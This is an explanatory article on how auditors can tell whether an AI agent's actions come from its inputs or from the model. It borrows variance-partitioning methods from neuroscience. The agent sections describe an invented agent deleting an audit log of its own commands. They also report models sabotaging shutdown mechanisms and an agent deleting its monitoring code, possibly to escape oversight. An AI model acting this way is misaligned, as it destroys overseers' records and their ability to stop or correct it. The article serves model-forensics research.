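# Separating input-driven from internally generated behaviour in language model agents

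## What it means for an agent's action to come from its inputs or from the model

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by writing text, calling tools such as a file system or a web browser, reading the results and continuing. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and manage computer systems. When an agent does something harmful or odd, an auditor has to find out what caused it. The cause may be something the agent read, such as a vague instruction or a misleading document, or it may be the model itself, which might act in much the same way after reading something quite different. Researchers have several methods for telling these apart, some of them taken from neuroscience, where a similar question arises about brain activity with and without a stimulus.

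In an invented case, a company asks an agent to free up space on a server and "clean up anything from the old runs". The agent lists the files, finds one called audit.log that records its own earlier commands, writes in its reasoning that the file is a leftover, and deletes it. The company needs that log. Did the instruction cause the deletion, or did the model?

### The agent loop

A language model is a large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced and that normally stay the same while the agent works. Its input is the context, which is all the text the model reads before producing its next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). For a given context the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

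p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature setting. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a higher one spreads it more evenly across tokens. A sampler draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the context. The model then computes new scores for the next token.

To turn a language model into an agent, engineers wrap it in a second program, often called a harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends a prompt to the model, which returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model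 returns a final message, sometimes after hundreds of tool calls. The harness also appends the model's reasoning and tool requests to the prompt, so each prompt is an exact prefix of the next.

The user's message is only a small part of the model's input. Before it, Codex inserts tool definitions, a description of file permissions, standing instructions from several places and the current working directory. Codex also sends the whole conversation with every request, so the model can use information from an earlier step only if it is in the context. Because the context length is limited, Codex replaces a conversation that passes a set length with a shorter list of items. In the version Bolin described, one of those items is encrypted, so an auditor with a complete transcript may still lack part of the input the model had when it acted.

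### Four sources of an action

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, put the dependence into one line, which in slightly adapted notation reads:

a_t ~ π_θ( · | H_t ),  where H_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t)

The agent samples its action a at step t from a policy π, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. These probabilities depend on the model's weights θ and the history H, which contains everything the agent has observed (o) and done (a) so far. The source of an action could therefore lie in the weights, the observations, the agent's own earlier actions, or the random draw.

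| Source | What belongs to it | In the log-file case |
|---|---|---|
| External input | System prompt, user messages, tool outputs, retrieved documents | The words "clean up anything from the old runs"; the file listing |
| Self-generated context | The agent's reasoning, earlier actions, notes and memories | The sentence that calls audit.log a leftover |
| Weights | The numbers that training produced | A tendency to treat "clean up" as "delete" |
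| Sampling | The random draw of each token | A draw that began a delete command when a question to the user was also fairly probable |

Some parts of an agent's context are hard to classify as either external input or the model's own output. In an example from Qian and colleagues, a customer asks for an update on a delayed parcel, and the agent immediately issues a refund because its memory records that earlier refunds earned high scores. Qian and colleagues group retrieved memories with observations from the environment. But if the agent wrote the memory itself, the memory is self-generated context, and if it wrote the memory because customers had praised its refunds, the memory is also a response to external input.

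The same regress applies to everything the agent writes. A task with no stored memories starts with no self-generated context, so any that appears later came from external input, weights and sampling. Self-generated context still matters, because a single unlikely sample can put "this file is a leftover" into the context, and every later step can then build on that sentence.

The formula also shows that every action depends on both the context and the weights, so the question "input or model?" has no literal answer. A model with different weights might have responded to the same instruction by asking a question, and the original model would have had no clean-up to perform without the instruction. An auditor can make progress with narrower questions: which change to the input would have prevented the deletion, over what range of inputs the deletion recurs, and whether another model would have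 done the same given the same context.

### Cause as a difference

All of these questions rest on one idea of causation. The philosopher David Lewis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, described a cause as "something that makes a difference" from what would have happened without it. For the log file, the question is what the agent would have done if the instruction had been clearer and everything else had stayed the same.

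An agent's behaviour varies from run to run, so one rerun is weak evidence. The auditor needs the action rate, which is the share of repeated runs from the same context in which the agent takes the action in question. The auditor estimates it by resampling, which means picking a point in the transcript, such as just after the file listing, and running the model from there many times. If the agent deletes the log in k of n runs, the estimated rate is r = k/n, with a standard error of about √(r(1 − r)/n). Thirty deletions in 100 runs give a rate of 30%, with a 95% margin of error of roughly nine percentage points either way. At that rate, the agent leaves the log alone in most runs, so chance played a large part in the original incident.

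A counterfactual edit changes one part of the context to test whether the action rate changes. Suppose the auditor rewrites the instruction as "compress the outputs of the old runs and keep all logs", resamples, and finds one deletion in 100. The new wording then lowered the deletion rate by about 29 percentage points. That figure applies only to this particular replacement. Deleting the sentence altogether, or adding "ask if unsure", might give a different number.

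Now suppose a second model deletes the log in 1% of runs under either wording. Changing the instruction lowers the first model's 30% deletion rate by 29 percentage points, and so does switching to the second model. If we attribute 29 points to each, they add up to 58, which is more than the whole rate. This happens because those deletions require both the vague wording and the first model. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one cause depends on another. When causes interact, there is no uniquely correct way to divide the rate into an input part and a model part.

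The behaviour of real agents also depends on both their inputs and the model. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. The models differed substantially in how often they sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, and the clarity of the instruction also changed their behaviour. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson gave several models the same scenario, which included incriminating company documents. Kimi K2.5 often disclosed the wrongdoing, while DeepSeek v3.2 never did.

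The counterfactual test counts many things as causes of a single action. The agent would not have deleted the log if it had lacked permission to delete files, or if the disk had been half empty, so its permissions and the state of the disk are also causes in Lewis's sense. The test doesn't rank these causes. An auditor chooses among them according to what was abnormal and what someone can change.

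### Dispositions

Philosophers call fragility a disposition: a glass is fragile if it would break when struck, even if nothing is striking it now. A model's disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across a stated range of contexts. A single deletion doesn't establish such a tendency, but a high rate of deletion over two hundred differently worded clean-up requests, on different servers and with different files at stake, is evidence of one.

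Much depends on how the range is stated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out how hard it is to list exactly what triggers fragility (striking, but perhaps also twisting or shaking) and what counts as its display (shattering, but perhaps also splintering). An auditor faces both problems, and has to decide, for example, whether emptying the log or moving it to a temporary folder counts as deleting it. The choice can change a result. In tests of whether models accept being shut down, Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, counted only successful sabotage as resistance. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment in which anything other than immediate compliance counted as resistance, including a harmless look around the file system.

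The range matters just as much when describing a model's general character. According to *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), a measured disposition is meaningful only to the extent that it recurs across items, framings and tasks. People who fill in questionnaires sometimes agree with whatever statement they see, and a profile built on such answers reflects the questionnaire's wording. *EigenBench* (2025), a test that scores how well models live up to stated values, does conclude that models have dispositions that persist across prompts. It combined five models with five persona prompts, and the persona accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the model for 21%. The conclusion seems fair, though the percentages depend on those five personas and would change with a milder or more extreme set.

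An action can still depend partly on the model's disposition even if editing the input stops it. The Google DeepMind experiment is a close real parallel to the log file. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it in advance that a shutdown message might arrive and that it should comply. The model complied at once in 84% of 1,000 runs, and in 100% after the researchers made explicit that the shutdown took priority over the maths. A thousand runs without a failure still allow a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The researchers concluded that ambiguity explained the resistance better than a drive for self-preservation, but allowed that the model could still have a mild preference for self-preservation.

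A commenter on the post objected that the same numbers fit another account, in which the model reasons that a shutdown would interfere with its goal but gives an explicit order more weight. Another participant replied that reasoning about this one task was enough to explain the results, without a general drive to stay running. The edit showed that the ambiguity mattered, but it doesn't distinguish between the two accounts, because both predict full compliance once the order is clear. Likewise, a tendency to delete files when the instruction leaves room for it still counts as a disposition, and a clear instruction prevents the behaviour without removing the disposition.

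### Mistakes, misalignment and what to do about them

The company's next step depends on the answer. If the environment was at fault, the company should rewrite the instruction or take away the agent's permission to delete logs, and it can leave the model as it is. If the model was confused, a cheap safeguard may be enough. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers an agent that deletes the code that monitors it. If the agent was only trying to make the program faster, a simple text filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should prevent a repeat. If it meant to escape monitoring, it would find a way round the filter, and the company would need more robust and more expensive measures.

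The post calls this kind of inquiry model forensics. Its central distinction comes from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on preventing severe harm from AI. In the post's version, a bad action is misalignment if the system knew the action violated the user's intent and took it anyway, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. The paper refers to the developer's intent instead of the user's, which matters when the developer and user want different things.

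Shah and colleagues therefore recommend different remedies for mistakes and misalignment. To address mistakes, they suggest more capable models, automatic checks on actions before they take effect, gradual deployment, and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. For misalignment, they recommend better training, backed by monitoring and access controls that treat the model as an untrusted insider.

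A lot depends on what "knew" means, and Shah and colleagues use the word very broadly. They count harm as misalignment when it happens for intrinsic reasons that the designers would not endorse. Intrinsic reasons are factors present in the system or its training. The system need not be able to put them into words, as long as researchers could in principle train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to detect them. Extrinsic reasons lie in surroundings the system had no information about, as when it jokes about death to someone without knowing they are at a funeral. By this standard, if faulty training rewarded a model for deleting records, the resulting habit could count as misalignment even if no thought of disobedience ever occurred. Many people would call the habit a mistake instead, as would an auditor who applies the forensic wording in its ordinary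 sense. But the ordinary sense is also hard to apply to a model. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that one internal circuit may drive an action while another represents a negative judgement of it.

The definitions of mistake and misalignment do not match the division between input and disposition. A stable disposition can produce mistakes. For example, a model that always reads "clean up" as "delete" will keep deleting logs in the mistaken belief that the user asked for it. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper on model forensics, traces shortcuts by Kimi K2 Thinking to a real disposition towards actions that take less effort, yet its experiments gave no good evidence that the model believed it was going against the user's wishes. Misalignment, in turn, may appear only in certain contexts, since Shah and colleagues expect that some deployment settings could activate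 undesirable goals that do not show elsewhere. An auditor who has shown that the model deleted the log because the instruction was vague still has to ask whether the model believed the deletion went against the user's wishes.

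## How neuroscientists separate stimulus-driven from internal activity

Neuroscientists were working on a version of the auditor's question long before language model agents existed. A neuron in the visual part of the brain responds to what an animal sees, but it also fires when there is nothing to see, and its response to a given picture changes with the animal's alertness and attention. Neuroscientists call activity evoked if a stimulus drives it, and spontaneous if it occurs without a stimulus or varies independently of one. They separate the two mainly by dividing the variation across repeated trials into parts, or by modelling how activity would develop from one moment to the next if the input stopped.

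### Showing the same stimulus many times

In the basic experiment, a researcher shows an animal the same image many times, often a grating of moving stripes, and counts the spikes that one neuron fires in a fixed window, such as the second after the grating appears. (Spikes are the brief electrical pulses with which neurons signal.) The count differs from trial to trial even though the image does not. The researcher repeats this with other gratings and then splits the variance of all the counts using the law of total variance:

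Var(N) = Var(E[N|S]) + E[Var(N|S)]

N is the spike count, S is the stimulus, and E[N|S] is the average count for one stimulus. Var(E[N|S]) measures how much these averages differ between stimuli. E[Var(N|S)] measures how much the count varies while the stimulus stays the same, averaged over stimuli. The law of total variance is a mathematical identity that holds for any quantity with finite variance, so it also applies to a score for a language model's output, with the prompt in place of the stimulus.

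Suppose a researcher shows two gratings equally often while recording a neuron. The neuron fires 10 spikes on average for one grating, with a variance of 30, and 20 for the other, with a variance of 100. The averages 10 and 20 have a variance of 25, and the variances 30 and 100 average 65, so the total variance is 90 and the stimulus accounts for 28% of it. The researcher then replaces the second grating with one that produces 30 spikes on average, with a variance of 210. The variance of the averages rises to 100 and the average variance to 120, so the stimulus now accounts for 45% of the total, although the neuron is the same. The percentage depends on which stimuli the researcher chose, just as the percentages in EigenBench depended on the choice of personas.

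E[Var(N|S)] contains everything the researcher did not hold fixed, which may include drowsiness, shifts of attention, small eye movements and randomness in the neuron's own firing, so it does not measure internal activity alone. Separating these sources requires a model of how spikes arise.

### Fluctuating excitability

The simplest such model is the Poisson process, in which each spike occurs independently of the others. The variance of the spike count equals its mean, so a neuron that fires 10 spikes on average should have a variance of 10. In the visual cortex, the variance is usually at least as large as the mean and often much larger. The modulated Poisson model, from 2014, attributes the excess variance to a fluctuating gain. The neuron's firing rate is the product of a drive f(S), which depends only on the stimulus, and a gain G, which represents the neuron's current excitability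 and doesn't depend on the stimulus. G has a mean of 1 and a variance of σ², and it changes slowly enough to be roughly constant within a trial.

If μ is the average count for a stimulus, then on a trial with gain G the count has both a mean and a variance of μG. Applying the law of total variance again, this time with the stimulus fixed and the gain varying, gives:

Var(N|S) = E[μG] + Var(μG) = μ + σ²μ²

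With a mean of 10 spikes and a gain variance of 0.2, the variance is 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 30. Of this, 10 comes from the Poisson process and 20 from fluctuating excitability. The balance shifts with the strength of the response, even though the gain variance stays at 0.2:

| Mean count | Poisson variance | Gain variance contribution | Total | Share from gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 17% |
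| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 67% |
| 40 | 40 | 320 | 360 | 89% |

Researchers can estimate the gain variance without observing the gain, because the Poisson part of the response variance grows in proportion to the mean and the gain part grows with the square of the mean. Plotting variance against mean for many stimuli lets them estimate both parts. If the internal fluctuation were added to the drive instead of multiplying it, it would contribute the same variance at every mean, and the curve would have a different shape.

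The model was fitted to recordings from four stages of the visual pathway in anaesthetised macaques: the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus that receives signals from the eyes, and the cortical areas V1, V2 and MT. For one V1 neuron, differences between stimuli accounted for 47% of the total variance, gain for 47.5% and Poisson noise for 5.5%. Across the 785 recorded neurons, gain fluctuations grew stronger along the pathway. In the thalamus, most of the variance at a fixed stimulus looked like Poisson noise, whereas in the cortex most of it came from gain. The same held in area MT of awake monkeys, although the gain fluctuations were weaker and shorter-lived. In the anaesthetised animals, a neuron's excitability could drift for many minutes, so trials close together in time were not independent samples.

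These results showed that most of the variation researchers had treated as noise from random firing has structure, but they don't identify its source. Gain is anything that multiplies the response and isn't in the stimulus description, so attention, arousal and the depth of anaesthesia could all contribute. Some shared fluctuations aren't multiplicative. In *The Nature of Shared Cortical Variability*, Lin, Okun and colleagues (2015) needed both a multiplicative gain and an additive offset to describe populations of neurons in visual cortex, and the balance between the two could change over time.

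The partition also depends on how long the researcher counts spikes. According to Rupasinghe, Charles and Pillow (2025), in *Continuous partitioning of neuronal variability*, the 2014 framework applies only to counts in time bins of a given size and doesn't carry over to other sizes, a limitation they set out to remove with a continuous-time version. If the gain changes quickly, for example, its fluctuations average out within a long window, so the measured gain variance shrinks as the window grows. *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability* uses this effect to test whether gain is fast or slow, and finds that it is slow.

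A deeper difficulty, according to the same paper, is that the "internal" part of the variance could carry information about the input. Neurons adjust their responses according to the activity of their neighbours, and if that adjustment is itself noisy, the size of the gain fluctuations will vary with the strength of the stimulus.

### When the Poisson assumption fails

In a Poisson process, the chance of a spike in the next millisecond doesn't depend on when the neuron last fired. Fluctuations in firing rate can only add to the variance of the spike count, so under the modulated Poisson model the variance can never be smaller than the mean. Yet many neurons outside the visual areas have a variance below their mean, and for them the 2014 formula would require a negative gain variance.

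Aghamohammadi, Chandrasekaran and Engel (2025), in *A doubly stochastic renewal framework for partitioning spiking variability*, replaced the Poisson process with a renewal process, in which the chance of a spike depends on the time since the last one. A number φ describes how irregular the spikes are once changes in firing rate have been taken out. It is the variance of the intervals between spikes divided by the square of their mean. A neuron that fires like a clock has φ = 0, a Poisson neuron has φ = 1, and a neuron that fires in irregular bursts can have a higher value. For a bin of length T and a firing rate λ that varies between trials, the variance of the count is approximately:

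Var(N) ≈ Var(λT) + φE[N] + (1 − φ²)/6

Researchers can measure Var(N) and E[N], but not φ or the rate variance Var(λT). Aghamohammadi and colleagues find these by counting spikes in bins of two lengths, T and 2T. If the rate hardly changes within either bin, doubling the length makes the rate variance four times as large but only doubles φE[N], so the two measurements are enough to solve for both.

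The correction can be large. For a neuron with a mean of 2 spikes per bin, φ = 0.5 and a rate variance of 1, the formula gives a total variance of 1 + 1 + 0.125 = 2.125. Someone who assumed a Poisson process would attribute 2 of this to random spiking and 0.125 to changes in rate, missing seven-eighths of the true rate variance.

In recordings from monkeys, Aghamohammadi and colleagues found an average φ of 1.22 in V4 (a visual area), 0.68 in the lateral intraparietal area (which links vision to movement) and 0.51 in the dorsal premotor cortex (which helps to plan movements). A Poisson model would therefore tend to overstate rate fluctuations in V4 and understate them in the other two areas. They checked the method on eight mouse neurons for which other researchers had recorded the voltage inside the cell, which gives a separate estimate of the firing rate. The φ estimates from the two approaches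 differed by 23% on average. V4 neurons were already known to become less variable when a monkey attends to a stimulus. Attention did not change φ, so the reduction in variability must come mainly from steadier firing rates.

Even this partition needs assumptions that don't come from the data. If the firing rate could jump up at the exact moment of every spike, it would fit any recording perfectly, and all the variability would count as changes in rate. Aghamohammadi and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the rate changes smoothly and that the spikes follow a renewal process. Both assumptions are reasonable, and the voltage recordings support them, but different ones would divide the same variability differently.

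### Why evoked and spontaneous activity do not simply add

If a response were just the spontaneous activity plus a fixed evoked part, researchers could isolate the stimulus-driven part by subtracting the activity measured before the stimulus. An influential experiment from the 1990s seemed to support this additive view. Arieli and colleagues used voltage-sensitive dyes to record activity across the visual cortex of cats. *Where's the Noise?* (Hartmann, Lazar and colleagues, 2015) recounts that Arieli's team could predict the response on a single trial almost perfectly by adding the activity just before the stimulus to the average response. The team compared a stimulus to a stone thrown into a wavy sea, where the new ripples ride on top of the existing waves.

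If a stimulus simply added the same evoked response to ongoing activity on every trial, the variance across trials would not change. In most experiments the variance falls instead, an effect known as variability quenching. A 2010 analysis covered 13 sets of spike recordings and one set of voltage recordings, from seven cortical areas in monkeys and cats. Variability dropped at stimulus onset in every set, whether the animals were awake or anaesthetised.

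The usual measure of variability in this work is the Fano factor, the variance of the spike count divided by its mean, which could fall after stimulus onset simply because the mean rises. The analysis controlled for this by discarding data points until the distribution of mean counts was the same before and after onset, and the Fano factor still fell. Variability also fell in the voltage of individual cells in cat V1, including for gratings that barely changed the average voltage. An experimenter who looked only at averages could therefore miss a strong effect of the stimulus on a neuron.

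Abbott, Rajan and Sompolinsky (2009), in *Interactions between Intrinsic and Stimulus-Evoked Activity in Recurrent Neural Networks*, offered an explanation based on a simulated network of 1,000 neurons. Each neuron i has an activation x_i that follows the equation:

τ dx_i/dt = −x_i + g Σ_j J_ij r_j + I_i

Here r_j is the firing rate of neuron j, J_ij is the randomly chosen strength of the connection from j to i, I_i is the external input, τ sets how quickly activity changes, and g scales all the connections. Without input, activity dies away to a constant background when g is below 1. When g is above 1, the neurons sustain each other's activity in a chaotic pattern that never repeats, even though the equation contains no noise.

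Researchers gave a chaotic network a constant input, switched on at a set moment. When the input was strong enough, the fluctuations stopped completely. The researchers then turned off the connections between neurons and created similar fluctuations by feeding in random noise from outside. The same input now made the fluctuations slightly larger. With both chaos and outside noise present, the input partly reduced variability, as happens in real cortex. This quenching of variability is thus evidence that a good part of the brain's variability comes from the same network that produces the response.

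The strength of the input matters too. When Abbott and colleagues used a weak oscillating input, each neuron showed a regular rhythm on top of its chaotic background. A stronger input removed the chaos and left only the rhythm. Treating the response as the sum of internal and input-driven activity may therefore be a fair approximation for weak inputs but a poor one for strong inputs. Even with the chaos gone, the network's connections still shaped how activity was distributed across neurons, so the response wasn't purely input-driven.

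Later experiments have shown that quenching isn't universal. *Thalamus exhibits less sensory variability quenching than cortex* reports that neurons in two parts of the thalamus were already much steadier than V4 neurons before the stimulus appeared, which may leave less variability to remove. In *Size tuning of neural response variability in laminar circuits* (2026), Nurminen, Bijanzadeh and colleagues varied the width of a grating while recording from all layers of V1 in two anaesthetised macaques. A grating that just filled the region of the visual field the neurons respond to reduced the Fano factor by a median of 34% in the upper layers and 14% in the deep ones. A very large grating brought some variability back in the upper layers. Gratings smaller than the neurons' region could raise variability above its pre-stimulus level, particularly in the middle and deep layers.

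An input can increase or decrease internal activity, depending on the input and where the researcher records. Subtracting a baseline from a response gives the change the stimulus caused, but the baseline activity may not continue during the response.

### Following activity through time

Spike counts sum up a whole trial in one number. To find out when the input matters, neuroscientists model how the state of a group of neurons changes from one moment to the next. In the notation used here, z is the state, u is the input and F is a function that gives the average change:

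next z = z + F(z, u) + noise

The autonomous part is F(z, 0), the change that would happen without any input. The input-driven part is F(z, u) − F(z, 0), the difference that the input makes. The two add up to F(z, u), but the input-driven part can depend on the state. Suppose F(z, u) = 0.1z + u(1 − z), with z between 0 and 1. When z = 0, an input of 0.2 moves the state by 0.2 and the autonomous part is zero. When z = 0.9, the same input moves the state by only 0.02, while the autonomous part is 0.09. This split assigns the interaction between state and input, the term −uz, entirely to the input. That is a convention, and a researcher who measured how the state's influence changes once the input is on would assign the term to the state.

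*Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applied this split to rats making a decision. Each rat heard clicks at random times from its left and right, and received water if it then turned to the side with more clicks. The random timing was essential because responses to the clicks gave information about the input-driven part, while activity during the silences between clicks gave information about the autonomous part. Electrodes in six regions of the front of the brain and the striatum, a deeper structure involved in choosing actions, recorded hundreds of neurons at once in 12 rats. The researchers then used a neural network to infer F from the spikes and click times.

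Two numbers were enough to describe the state. Early in a trial, the clicks pushed the state towards one choice or the other, and its own dynamics were weak. Later, the state moved in a new direction, driven mostly by those dynamics, and further clicks had little effect. Luo and colleagues proposed that this switch marks the moment when the rat commits to a choice.

They tested this with a simpler model that estimates the moment of commitment on each trial. Clicks influenced the rat's choice until that moment, when their influence dropped abruptly to zero. The moment varied widely between trials and sometimes came a second or more before the rat moved. When Luo and colleagues lined the trials up by the start of the clicks instead, the influence of the clicks seemed to change smoothly. A single figure for how much the choice depended on input would also have hidden the switch, because it would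 have averaged over a period when the clicks mattered a great deal and one when they didn't matter at all.

The test is limited because Luo and colleagues could identify a moment of commitment with the simpler model in only about 35% of trials. The model also assumes that clicks stop affecting the decision after commitment, and they fitted it to the rats' choices as well as the spikes, so the behavioural result isn't fully independent of the model. The change of regime is better supported, since the method that first revealed it made no such assumption and used no information about the choices.

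Other methods estimate the autonomous part by forecasting. BRAID (Vahidi, Sani and Shanechi, 2025) combines two neural networks. One estimates the current state from recorded activity and measured inputs. The other starts from that estimate and predicts activity several steps ahead using only the inputs. Because it gets no new recordings, it can predict well only if it has learned how the state develops by itself. In simulations where the true dynamics were known, BRAID recovered them closely. In recordings from the motor cortex of a monkey making a series of reaches, including what the monkey saw as an input improved predictions of both neural activity and movement. Better predictions suggest a better separation of the two parts, but this can't be checked directly in a real brain because the true dynamics are unknown.

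### Watching films with electrodes in place

The rats' clicks were simple inputs. Nentwich, Leszczynski and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic dynamic shapes responses to external stimulation in the human brain*, looked at something closer to everyday experience. They analysed 26 recording sessions with patients who had electrodes in their brains and who either watched video clips or rested. Their model is linear, and in a version with one recording site and one input it reads:

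y_t = a·y_{t−1} + b·x_t + e_t

The activity y at time t depends on the previous activity, the external input x and an unexplained remainder e. The coefficient b is the direct effect of the input, and a is the share of activity that the brain passes on from one step to the next. A single input pulse of size 1 produces a response of b, then ab, then a²b, and so on, which adds up to b/(1 − a). With b = 1 and a = 0.8, the total is 5, of which only 1 is the direct effect. The other 4 required both the input and the internal feedback, so, as with the deletions in the log-file example, there is no fair way to divide them between the two.

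In the full model, which included many sites and inputs such as film cuts, sounds and eye movements, the total response was stronger and lasted longer than the direct effect. The connections inferred during films were similar to those at rest but slightly weaker. Nentwich and colleagues concluded that the brain's response to a film largely reflects dynamics already present at rest. The film still determined when the responses occurred and which sites responded first, while the existing connections determined how the activity then spread and how long it lasted.

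They also observed a kind of quenching. At sites that responded to films, the unexplained remainder made up a smaller share of high-frequency activity during films. But they showed that this could happen without any suppression of internal fluctuations. If a site automatically lowers its sensitivity to keep its total activity constant, adding input makes everything else a smaller share of the total. A fall in the internal share can therefore mean less internal activity or more input, and telling these apart requires the absolute amounts as well as the shares.

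### Input that nobody measured

All of these methods divide activity according to the inputs that the researcher recorded. If an input is missing from the record, its effects are assigned to another part of the partition, usually the internal one. Nentwich and colleagues showed this by fitting the same recordings with and without the film's features. When they left the features out, they found more and stronger connections within the brain, because two sites that both respond to a film cut will seem to influence each other if the model doesn't include the cut. The difference was small but consistent, and it grew as they removed more features. They had no measure of what the films meant to the viewers, so some of the remaining connections may be spurious too.

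Studies of movement in mice found a larger effect of this kind. Running, and even fidgeting, goes along with changes in activity across the brain, including the primary visual cortex. Because a mouse's movements are not part of the images the researcher shows it, these changes looked like large-scale internal activity. They also raised the possibility that much of the "noise" in older experiments came from movements that nobody had recorded.

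Talluri, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements*, looked for the same effect in two macaques. They filmed each monkey's face and body while recording from 900 units (single neurons or small clusters) in early visual areas, then compared how well a model predicted the activity with and without the movements as input. Initially, movements helped to predict the activity, as they had in mice. But when a monkey moves its eyes, the image on its retina changes. They therefore separated periods when the monkey looked around freely from periods when it kept its gaze on a fixed point, so that they knew what it was seeing. Movements helped to predict the activity of 67% of units when the visual input was uncontrolled, but only 5% when it was controlled.

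Further checks supported the same conclusion. The extra predictive power came almost entirely from movements of the face, including eye movements and blinks, rather than the body. It shrank when the researchers cut the eye region out of the video, and also when they added eye position to the model. The monkeys still fidgeted while they held their gaze steady, so a lack of movement can't explain the result. Most of the apparent internal signal in these monkeys was visual input produced by their own eye movements. Talluri and colleagues suggest that mice and monkeys may differ in how they combine vision and movement, and they don't conclude that the mouse studies made the same mistake.

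Eye movements complicate any division between input and internal activity, because the animal causes them and they change what it sees. A similar problem arises when an agent runs a command and reads the output. The output is external input, but the agent received it only because of its own earlier action.

Neuroscientists also disagree about the motor cortex, which controls movement. In influential models of reaching, preparation puts the neurons in the right state and their activity then unfolds largely by itself. Schwartz, Mao and Hasse (2026) argue against this in *Continuous input drives motor cortical dynamics during reaching*. They built networks that combined artificial connections with firing rates from real recordings, and gave them outside input throughout the movement. The networks reproduced both the activity of individual neurons and the changes of state in the whole population,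 and the outside input was responsible for those changes. This shows that continuous input could drive the motor cortex, but not that it does, because a model that relies more on internal dynamics might fit the same recordings.

A short calculation shows why recordings from one area can fail to settle such a dispute. Suppose the activity z of an area follows z′ = az + u, where z′ is its rate of change and u is an input from elsewhere that follows a simple rule of its own, u′ = bu. Substituting u = z′ − az into the rule for u gives:

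z″ = (a + b)z′ − abz

The input no longer appears in the equation, so someone who records only z can describe it perfectly as an autonomous system whose next state depends on its present level and rate of change. In this example, b appears to be a property of the area, although it belongs entirely to the input. More recordings of z would not help. The researcher would have to record u as well, or interrupt it and see whether the activity continues.

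The dispute also depends on where researchers draw the boundary of the system. A signal that reaches the motor cortex from another part of the brain is an external input to the motor cortex but internal to the animal. The same signal could count as evidence for either answer if researchers didn't say which system they meant.

### Variability in a network without randomness

The neural activity that remains after accounting for the stimulus and the slow changes in excitability may not be due to chance. Hartmann and colleagues tested this with a simulated network in which nothing is random once it is running. Each neuron is either on or off, and turns on when its total input passes a threshold. The connections between neurons strengthen or weaken according to the order in which the neurons fire, while other rules keep overall activity within bounds. The researchers trained the network on sequences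 of letters, with each letter activating a particular group of neurons.

Individual neurons fired irregularly, with intervals between spikes close to those of a Poisson process. The network also responded differently to the same stimulus on different trials, and its variability fell when a stimulus arrived. Researchers had often taken features like these as signs of a noisy brain. In this network, the variation came entirely from the state the network was in when the stimulus appeared. Var(N|S) is therefore large, but Var(N|S, Z) is zero, where Z is that exact state.

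Adding a small amount of real noise to the network produced similar results. Variability across trials therefore can't by itself show whether a system is random, because unrecorded differences in its starting state can also cause variability. Neuroscientists can't return a brain to exactly the same state for a second trial. An auditor who has an agent's complete context can come much closer by resampling from it. But if the auditor repeats only the user's request while the files or the earlier conversation differ, the results will vary for the same reason the network's did.

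The starting state can also determine how an ambiguous stimulus is interpreted. Hartmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which people looked at a drawing that can be seen as either a vase or two faces. Activity in a face-selective brain area before the drawing appeared predicted which one they reported. The simulated network showed a comparable effect with ambiguous input. In both cases, the stimulus limited the possible responses and the internal state determined which one occurred.

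Earlier input can also shape spontaneous activity. As young ferrets mature, activity in their visual cortex without a stimulus comes to resemble the activity that visual scenes evoke, and the resemblance increases most for natural scenes. The simulated network developed a similar match through training, because the letters it received shaped the connections that later produced its spontaneous activity. A researcher who began recording after the training would classify that activity as internal, even though its structure came from earlier input.

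## Measuring how much an agent's behaviour varies with prompt, model and sampling

Researchers can divide up the behaviour of language models in much the same way as spike counts. The prompt, or more generally the context, takes the place of the stimulus, the model takes the place of the animal, and each run is a trial. In the simplest design, researchers give every prompt to every model and repeat each combination many times. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, describe the results with this equation:

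Y_mpr = μ + α_m + β_p + (αβ)_mp + ε_mpr

Y_mpr is the outcome of run r when model m receives prompt p, and μ is the average of all outcomes. α_m is model m's average minus μ, and β_p is prompt p's average minus μ. The interaction (αβ)_mp is what remains of the average for model m on prompt p after subtracting μ, α_m and β_p. ε_mpr is the outcome of a single run minus the average for its model and prompt. If every combination of model and prompt has the same number of runs, the variances of α_m, β_p, (αβ)_mp and ε_mpr add up to the variance of Y_mpr.

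This kind of analysis belongs to generalizability theory, a statistical theory of test scores that estimates how far a score from one set of conditions would hold under others the researcher considers equally acceptable. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies the theory to language models that grade text, and points out that agreement between repeated runs generalises only to the same prompt and model. Similarly, an agent that deletes a log in all 100 runs from one context might never do so under a different instruction.

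### What varies at a fixed context

When an auditor resamples from the same point, the runs differ because the sampler draws different tokens. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't quite remove the differences. As Haase and colleagues note, graphics processors split calculations into parallel parts and handle requests in batches, which can change the order in which numbers are added, and rounding makes the sum depend slightly on that order. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher, and the runs then diverge.

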